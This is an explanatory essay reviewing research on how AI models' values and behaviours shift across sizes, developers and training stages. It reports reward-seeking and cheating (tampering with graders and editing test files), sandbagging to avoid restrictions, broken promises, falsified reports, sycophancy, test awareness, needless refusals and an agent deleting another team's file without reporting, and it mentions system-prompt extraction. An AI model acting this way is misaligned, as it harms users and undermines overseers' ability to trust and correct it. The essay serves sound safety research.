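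*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared several sizes of model within the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families and found no systematic link between size and willingness to endorse limits on rights. The driving dilemmas may have given a different result because most people would save five pedestrians rather than one, so a model has a clear majority view to learn. People disagree much more about when a government may restrict speech, and on such questions developers' choices may matter more than size.

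*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a 2026 study of how groups of models form opinions, found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across topics, but models from the same family agreed more strongly. The 12-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 were closer to each other than to models from other companies. Shared data and post-training would produce this pattern. A sample with many models from one family can therefore make agreement look more general than it is.

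The best experiment would be to train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same post-training, and measure each model's preferences twice to estimate the noise. If the rankings still changed in a consistent direction with size after correcting for noise, and explaining the options to the smaller models didn't remove the difference, size would be the likely cause.

### Agreement among the models of 2026

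Newer models still agree on a good deal, sometimes more than people do. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models compare moral profiles that combined several acts. On one set of comparisons, two human participants agreed only about as often as expected by chance, while all ten models' rankings favoured the same profile every time. A better understanding of human opinion can't fully explain the models' agreement, because people were split. Some shared feature of their training must have led the models to the same choices.

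Models differ more when researchers look for hard cases. Anthropic examined dilemmas chosen because leading models responded to them very differently, and found that some values clustered by developer. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, OpenAI models on efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok on emotional connection. Choosing dilemmas this way guarantees disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee that models from the same developer will favor the same values.

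The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, now publicly tracks some of these preferences. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of models that include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model compares every pair in both orders, with reasoning turned off, on several questions, such as whom it trusts more and whose influence it would rather see grow. The main finding is that models clearly favour some people, companies and countries over others, but this doesn't show whether different models have the same favourites. The dashboard publishes a separate ranking for each model and question, so researchers can calculate how far the models agree and whether their agreement varies by question.

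A simpler test suggests that a developer's training may produce exceptions. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a test in which models chose their favourite person from a list that included Gandhi and four technology executives. Over ten runs, nearly every model picked Gandhi. Two Grok models always picked Elon Musk, and one explained that he had founded the company that built it. A more capable Grok might understand Gandhi's achievements better and still choose Musk if its developer's training continued to favour that answer.

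## What changes from one released version to the next

If new releases choose differently from old ones mainly because they are more capable, retraining a model without making it more capable should have little effect on its values. If developers' training choices matter more, retraining alone should be enough to change the model's values, and those values could shift in different directions from one release to the next.

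### Two versions of Claude Opus

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in everyday use. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, about 5,000 for each model in each of 20 languages. They took the 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild*, merged them by hand into 339, and had Claude mark which ones appeared in the model's responses in each conversation.

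Some values, such as warmth and encouragement, tend to appear together, so the researchers compressed the 339 labels into four axes. One runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution (guarding against harm). The others run from warmth to rigor, from depth to brevity, and from candor about uncertainty to "execution" (a polished and confident answer). The four axes capture 15% of the variation in the labels, so two versions could differ in ways the axes miss, especially on a value that rarely comes up.

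Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and towards depth by 0.23, while Opus 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.09 and brevity by 0.08. These leanings are measured against the average of all the conversations, a third of which came from each model, so the three models' leanings must add up to roughly zero on each scale. Opus 4.6's lean towards deference may therefore mean only that Opus 4.7 pulled the average towards caution.

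Opus 4.7 is 0.33 standard deviations more cautious than Opus 4.6. If each model's conversations follow a bell curve of about the same width, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 conversation about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for identical models. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small relative to the variation between conversations. The differences still match people's impressions, such as users' comments that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models.

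People might also bring different problems to different models, so the researchers controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. The last control is imperfect because the values users express depend partly on the model's earlier answers. For example, repeated warnings may well make users impatient.

The model's size doesn't seem to explain the new caution. Sonnet is Anthropic's smaller line, yet Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are only 0.05 apart on the caution axis. They differ more on warmth versus rigor, where Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 and Opus 4.6 towards rigor by 0.10. Anthropic thinks its character training, among other things, probably shaped these differences, but it hasn't traced any of them to a particular decision. Three models are too few to rule out ability as a cause.

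With the same controls, Claude's values also varied by language, leaning most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Changing the language doesn't change a model's weights, so a company that compared an old version's English conversations with a new version's Hindi ones could easily mistake the effect of language for an effect of the upgrade.

### Where written rules leave room

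Developers write down the values they want their models to have, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that such documents don't settle. They had language models write more than 300,000 queries that each set two values against each other, then gave the queries to twelve models from four developers. One query asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less. Claude Opus 4 argued for fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit.

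A Claude model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. On more than 70,000 queries, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Models from the same developer also disagreed. Even with near-duplicates removed, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored at least three points apart on 9,245 queries, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did so on 21,953.

Some of the disagreement between the two Claude models came from outside the models. Anthropic had released Opus 4 with a separate filter against biological weapons, and the filter also blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Anyone who inferred values from the two products' answers would mistake this for a difference in values.

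Refusals didn't consistently rise or fall with ability either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the queries on which the models disagreed most, and it refused harmless requests more often than later Claude models did. When a user asked for code that used "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the Rust programming language, the larger models refused, while the smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

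Zhang and colleagues also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five broke it in 9.7% of the queries on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. The researchers think that many of these failures come from the document itself. For instance, it tells models to assume that users mean well but also to withhold dangerous information, and some requests make it impossible to do both. (The three language models that judged compliance agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the failures are debatable.)

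Two versions could follow the same document equally well and still choose differently where its rules conflict, because the document doesn't settle those cases.

### Which stage of training moves values

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) tracked its effect on small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They asked checkpoints 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

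They compared two popular sets of examples. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its answers on these topics were neutral. Alpaca consists of machine-written instructions and answers, and 67% of the answers were supportive. After training on WildChat, a Llama model with 3 billion weights was 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and its neutrality had nearly peaked after only 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral.

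Nobody designed either dataset to teach views on immigration. Scores on general ability tests did not decline after the training, so lost ability is an unlikely explanation. The simplest explanation is that the models picked up the stance of the examples along with the skill of following instructions.

Developers then usually train the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The most direct method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Another method, PPO, trains a reward model on the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Bhatia and colleagues report that this stage changed the models' stances very little with two standard datasets. That claim seems too strong, because SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised support on climate change by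 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

The researchers suspected that the data were responsible, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style. They tested this with a new set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. Weakening PPO's penalty allowed larger changes. The preference stage can therefore change a model's stance a great deal if the paired answers take opposing positions and the training method allows large changes.

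The Allen Institute for AI published the data and a checkpoint from every stage of training for its open model Olmo 3, so researchers can study the whole process. Researchers ranked 265 values at five points in the training of the 7-billion-parameter version, using Zhang and colleagues' queries. The ranking changed most during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and during DPO, less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and least during reinforcement learning.

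The instruction examples, which included safety data, moved values such as "trauma responsiveness" up the ranking. DPO then partly reversed this, and safety ranked fairly low in the finished model. A developer who tested the model only before and after post-training would miss both changes.

A dataset can have the opposite of its intended effect. The researchers also used DPO to train an Olmo checkpoint on pairs of answers meant to reward harmlessness, and the model became less safe. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself.

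Olmo's reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could verify, which may be why it changed the ranking so little. The ranking is also a limited measure, because how often a model refuses requests explains much of it, and one change in refusals can move dozens of values at once. A ranking of values in chat answers might also miss reward-seeking, which other experiments have found during reinforcement learning.

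Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger models. Its researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released versions. The two versions scored about the same on moral dilemmas, refusing harmless requests, and cheating in a programming task. The researchers don't claim this holds for other companies' models or for later Gemini models.

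This makes the example answers important, but developers can't always control a model's values by selecting examples. Google DeepMind also reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. Two releases can therefore share an unwanted trait even if the developer tried to filter it out in between.

### Small imbalances in the data

Developers rarely decide what share of their training examples should take each side of a political question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how much that share matters. They used survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. For each pair of groups, they made eleven training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained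 three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

To measure the result, they counted the questions on which a model gave each group's majority answer, n₁ and n₂, and calculated

Agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives that answer to 90 of 100 questions and the Republican answer to the other 10. Its agreement with Democrats is 0.9, so it has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

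All the models amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered. This remained true when the researchers used the models' full probabilities, so it wasn't only a result of taking each model's most likely answer, which could turn a 70% lean into the same answer every time. On questions the training hadn't covered, the models' leanings moved less, and mostly as the share rose from 30% to 70%. So near an even split, a modest change in the mix could affect a model's opinions on subjects that none of the new examples mention.

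The order of the training methods also mattered. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then had DPO, some had GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and some had both, in either order. Fine-tuning alone and sequences ending in DPO amplified imbalances most, while sequences ending in GRPO amplified them least. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO trains a model by comparing the rewards of several of its answers to the same question. DPO makes a model confident, so its answers are mostly the same, and a later round of GRPO has little to compare.

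When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the proportions in the training data. Reasoning reduced the amplification but didn't remove the leaning. If a developer turns reasoning on by default in a new release, the model's opinions may therefore look more moderate even if the mix in the training data hasn't changed.

A model's earlier training can also limit what a later stage achieves. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained them further. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought any of them back to the middle. DPO on a balanced set left them close to where they started, and for some versions no mixture was enough when the later training included GRPO. Developers who build a new release by training an old one further may therefore keep leanings that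 the new data don't contain. (The leanings also passed to other models through distillation.)

Models with the same final leaning can differ in how firmly they hold it. In one test, researchers intervened to change models' answers without changing their weights. Models that had leaned Republican from the start changed 2% of their answers, while models that began neutral and moved to the Republican side later changed 10%. A test that recorded only each model's usual answers wouldn't detect this difference.

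These effects are probably larger than a normal release would produce, because the training sets contained only multiple-choice opinion questions, which are a tiny part of what a commercial assistant learns from. The experiment is better evidence of how an unplanned change can happen than of how large the change would be.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, unintentionally made it flatter users, validate their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

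OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

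With made-up numbers, the effect might look like this:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Combined score at 80% and 20% | Combined score at 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Changing the weights reverses which answer wins, even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed and the model is no more capable. Unlike in the earlier code review example, OpenAI had changed what its training signal rewarded. The behavior it intended was still the same, as its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.

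Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted it to have. That description is fair if "goals" means effective values.

Fortune also reports a rival explanation, that the model's system prompt might have caused the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the prompt from before and after the withdrawal, and he pointed to differences between the two. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce the flattery before it restored the old model, so the two versions would have differed whatever the original cause. OpenAI says the edit removed much of the harm, which suggests that instructions could suppress a good part of the new behaviour without retraining.

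The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users. User approval was a poor way to catch sycophancy, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

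Five major updates had changed GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch, so users were already getting different behaviour under one name. The withdrawn update is an unusually clear case because restoring an earlier version undid the change within days. However, OpenAI hasn't published the effect of each part of the update, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

### Cheating rates across developers

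If training choices matter a lot, equally capable models from different developers should behave differently. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

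The tracker and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), give these rates:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
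| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The Claude models' 4.1% could therefore come mostly from one scenario or from occasional cheating in many. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8%, which looks like a general tendency.

The full range, from 0.8% to 62.8%, doesn't show the effect of training alone, because the models may also differ in ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation than Gemini 4, and Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are a fairer comparison because they came out a day apart in November 2026, and their rates differ tenfold. But they could still differ in ability. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to match models on a separate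 test of ability and then compare how often they cheat.

The two GPT-6.2 models cheat at nearly the same rate, as do the two Claude models, even though developers normally sell such models side by side because they differ in ability or cost. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. We would expect this if each company's training largely determined how often its models cheat. However, the two Gemini 4 models have quite different rates despite coming from the same company.

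Google's three models come closest to a series of releases measured on one behaviour, cheating. The rates were 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The two Gemini 4 models came out six days apart, so the three aren't successive generations. The newer models cheated less, even though a more capable model should be able to find more ways to cheat. Google may have trained harder against cheating, or the newer models may have needed shortcuts less often because they could do the work.

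Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating could be poor judgement. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An agent that didn't care about the other team might do this, but so might one that failed to check who was using the file. A more capable agent would be less likely to make the second mistake, even if its values were the same.

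Rates also depend heavily on the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. That figure can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% to show how much OpenAI reduced the problem between versions, because the institute set hacking exercises, in which looking for a way around an obstacle is much of the job, while Gray Swan set ordinary work. Only the same test on both models could show how much the behaviour had changed.

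## Whether reinforcement learning for capability changes what a model aims at

Two released models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one cheats more than the other. A single training run is easier to interpret, because a late checkpoint differs from an early one mostly in having had more of the same training. If training for capability changes a model's effective values, the change should show up between checkpoints.

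Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for one such shift during the reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 more capable. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they measured *reward-seeking*, which is acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. In one example, a user asked a checkpoint from late in training for an odd number, but stray metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model decided to ignore the user and satisfy the grader.

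### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. GPT-5.5 recognised one such prompt as a test and submitted code in the style the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore use further training to teach the model what the grader prefers. They describe a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to Python code with double quotation marks, while the people who use coding assistants prefer single ones. A language model expands each preference into about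 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe only the preferences, not how AI models respond to them, so the model being trained has no behaviour to copy.

The researchers train one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

Gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the users prefer them)

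If the first copy uses double quotes 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap. The researchers convert the rates to log-odds before averaging over different tests, because a rate already near 100% has little room to rise.

They use two parties with opposing preferences because an earlier version with only one party gave misleading results. In that version, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too.

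To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In nearly every comparison, the gaps pointed to the party that the version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training moved it towards users.

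### Early and late checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They used four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) and three harmless choices of coding style. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions, and ran them on 14 coding tests.

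Averaged over the tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between parties other than the grader, such as users and leadership, stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems, but much less clear on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, where a few comparisons showed a slight fall.

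Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the job then turns out to be impossible without that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
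|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so that rate is not the result of teaching the model to lie. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%. The early checkpoint became more honest with either set of documents, probably because both sets discuss promises and honesty at length. In a task that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two sets was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

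The promise task shows that something other than reduced randomness changed between the early and late checkpoints. When the grader rewarded finishing, the early checkpoint kept its promise 60% of the time, and less randomness should have made that majority choice more common. Instead, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. The flat comparisons between other parties are weaker evidence because those gaps were close to zero, and making a model more consistent wouldn't turn no preference into a preference.

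The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce two models that edit the test files instead of solving the problem. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one trick.

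### One run, before safety training

These results come from one run of one model family, with four checkpoints for coding style and two for honesty. None of the checkpoints had been through safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short. The models didn't always recall the documents when they were relevant, even if they could answer direct questions about them, so a small gap may mean only that the model didn't recall the belief.

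The researchers concluded that neither of two explanations for the rise was adequate: late checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or they might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall the documents.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. This agrees with the small change reinforcement learning made to Olmo's ranking of values. Both results could be right, because Olmo probably had far less of this training than o3. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

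### Reasoning about graders

Some evidence about o3 comes from what it wrote while it worked. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied part of the same capability training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model was given, as when a tabletop game player uses knowledge their character couldn't have.

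Over the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming, the wider category that includes these remarks, rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the rise, because in the task about falsifying reports, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed.

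In one task, the model fills in a private survey about the powers it would like, then has to give a copy to a safety board that may deny them. As training went on, the model reasoned about a wider range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it began. If values are defined by choices, that isn't a change in values. A model may think about its grader and still disregard it, or learn to satisfy its grader without mentioning it.

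Højmark and colleagues also tested o3 checkpoints in situations designed to bring out reward-seeking. The two checkpoints they report on had nearly the same results, reasoning openly about the grader in 30–32% of cases and acting to satisfy it in 39–42%. The paper cites an Anthropic experiment that gives better evidence that thinking about the grader affects behavior. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

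OpenAI's later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects on o3:

| Task | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying reports | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately failing a test to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model in the first task had learned to be honest for its own sake or to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. In a third task, an impossible programming job, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

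Olmo's published checkpoints show more fully where this reasoning comes from. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that during pretraining, the model almost never mentioned being tested. Such remarks became much more common with supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply when the model learned from preferred and rejected answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. A later version that differed only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning made them roughly twice as often. Together with the failed replication, this suggests that a model can become more aware of tests without becoming much more inclined to please a grader.

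### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly, so o3 could have come to think about graders more often even though OpenAI didn't set out to reward that. Breeding can have the same effect. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations many also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

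Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let T be the average of s over all the answers a model might give. One training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω, which is above 1 for answers that become more likely and below 1 for the rest. The new probabilities still have to add up to 1, so ω averages 1 over the old answers. The new average of the trait is the old average of ω × s, and therefore

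ΔT = average(ω × s) − average(ω) × average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend, for any reason, to be the ones that training makes more likely.

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a programming question. Two are correct, and the grader rewards only correctness. One of the correct answers happens to include reasoning about the grader.

| Answer | Correct | Reasons about the grader (s) | Chance before | ω | Chance after |
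|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 25% | 1.4 | 35% |
| B | Yes | 0 | 25% | 1.4 | 35% |
| C | No | 0 | 25% | 0.6 | 15% |
| D | No | 0 | 25% | 0.6 | 15% |

The average of ω × s is 1.4 ÷ 4, or 0.35, and the average of s is 0.25. The trait's frequency therefore rises from 25% to 35% in one step, though the trait contributed nothing to the reward. If only answer C had shown the trait, its frequency would have dropped to 15%. If both A and D had shown it, its frequency would have stayed at 50%. If no answer had shown the trait, this step couldn't have created it.

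In this small example, the trait would level off at 50% once the wrong answers had disappeared, because the reward gives A no advantage over B. For the trait to reach 100%, reasoning about the grader would have to help the model find correct answers, or at least answers that the grader accepts.

The full equation has another term, average(ω × Δs), for cases where the same answer's score changes during the step. For a trait judged from the text alone, this term is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. The term matters for traits that researchers measure inside the network, where training can change how the model represents the same idea.

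Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on small language models. In one experiment, a model with half a billion weights answered arithmetic questions with four options, each with a hint from a user. Only correct answers earned reward. If the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the final test. If they were right 25% of the time or less, wrong hints had almost no effect on it. The reward rule was the same throughout, so whether the model learned to defer to users depended on how often the training hints were right.

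Following a hint that is right half the time earns more reward for a model that would otherwise guess among four options. So deference here helped earn reward, rather than just accompanying something else that did. The researchers' simulation separates the two more clearly. Each possible answer had a hidden quality that alone determined its reward, and a separate trait was more common among good answers. The trait spread even though it didn't affect reward, and it declined when the researchers made it more common among bad answers.

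They also followed 15 internal features of a larger model during 20 steps of training on word problems. The equation's estimate of each change correlated at 0.98 with the measured change. A high correlation is expected, because the equation is a mathematical identity that must hold when the probabilities are accurate and the trait scores are fixed. It also requires the probabilities from after the training step, so it can account for a change but can't forecast one, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge.

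To forecast the course of training, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assumes that reward rises at a rate proportional to its standard deviation across a model's answers to the same question. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.3 when 90% are right, so progress slows as the model improves. Beam's developers fitted one constant on a single run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results.

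They also found that behaviours already present after supervised fine-tuning help predict how the finished model will behave, but that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common those behaviours are. In Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini models, fine-tuning alone gave about the same scores as full post-training, but this result may therefore not hold for other training recipes.

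### More varied training

Whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking may depend on how many kinds of task it includes. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training updates in total. With one kind of task, all 10,000 can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the updates are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each such trick is reinforced by only about 100. But a habit that helps on every task, such as working out what the grader rewards, can still be reinforced by all 10,000, as long as what the model learns on one task carries over to the rest.

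The essay *Physics of RL* turns this into a simple mathematical model. Each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or a skill specific to the task, and whichever earns more becomes more common. The outcome depends on three quantities: which approach works better at the start, how quickly each improves with practice, and how well each transfers between tasks. Practice goes mostly to the approach that the model already uses, so an early lead can grow. (Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" and examines how the starting checkpoint shapes what follows.)

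In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, provided there were enough different tasks. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the number of tasks needed by a roughly constant factor.

The result depends on assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills. The essay's author calls several other assumptions unrealistic, such as that getting better at a task doesn't help a model that is also reasoning about reward. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well, though it has nothing to do with reward.

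That comment exposes a gap in the argument that varied training favours reward-seeking. Variety should favour any general habit over narrow tricks, but "do what the user is asking for" is as general as "do what the grader rewards", and the two earn the same reward wherever the grader is accurate. Variety alone would favour reward-seeking only if graders are often wrong in ways a model can detect, or if what the grader rewards is easier to work out than what the user wants.

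*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for studying how training changes a model's traits. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. They say such measurements offer a way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. If *Physics of RL* is right about the variety of training tasks, two models with equal training budgets could end up with different aims because one was trained on a wider range of tasks.

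### Values taught before reinforcement learning

OpenAI ran a midtraining experiment to find out whether a developer can settle a model's values first and add capability afterwards. Documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs affected the model's answers to similar questions but had little effect on realistic tests. OpenAI trained aligned and misaligned versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of these documents each, and a third version on none. All three then had the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, and ended up about equally capable.

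The versions still differed on questions close to the documents, so some effect of the documents survived reinforcement learning. On chat tests, both versions that had read documents did as well as or better than the version that had read none. On one of those tests, the version that had read the misaligned documents behaved better than the one that had read the aligned documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may have mattered more than whether the AIs in the documents were aligned.

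More reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did. Scores on all but one of the chat tests improved as training went on, though none of the training tasks were about good behaviour. The model's aims may have improved, or it may have become better at working out what graders want, which should also raise its scores on alignment tests because they have graders too. The results are consistent with both explanations, and OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the things that future work should control for.

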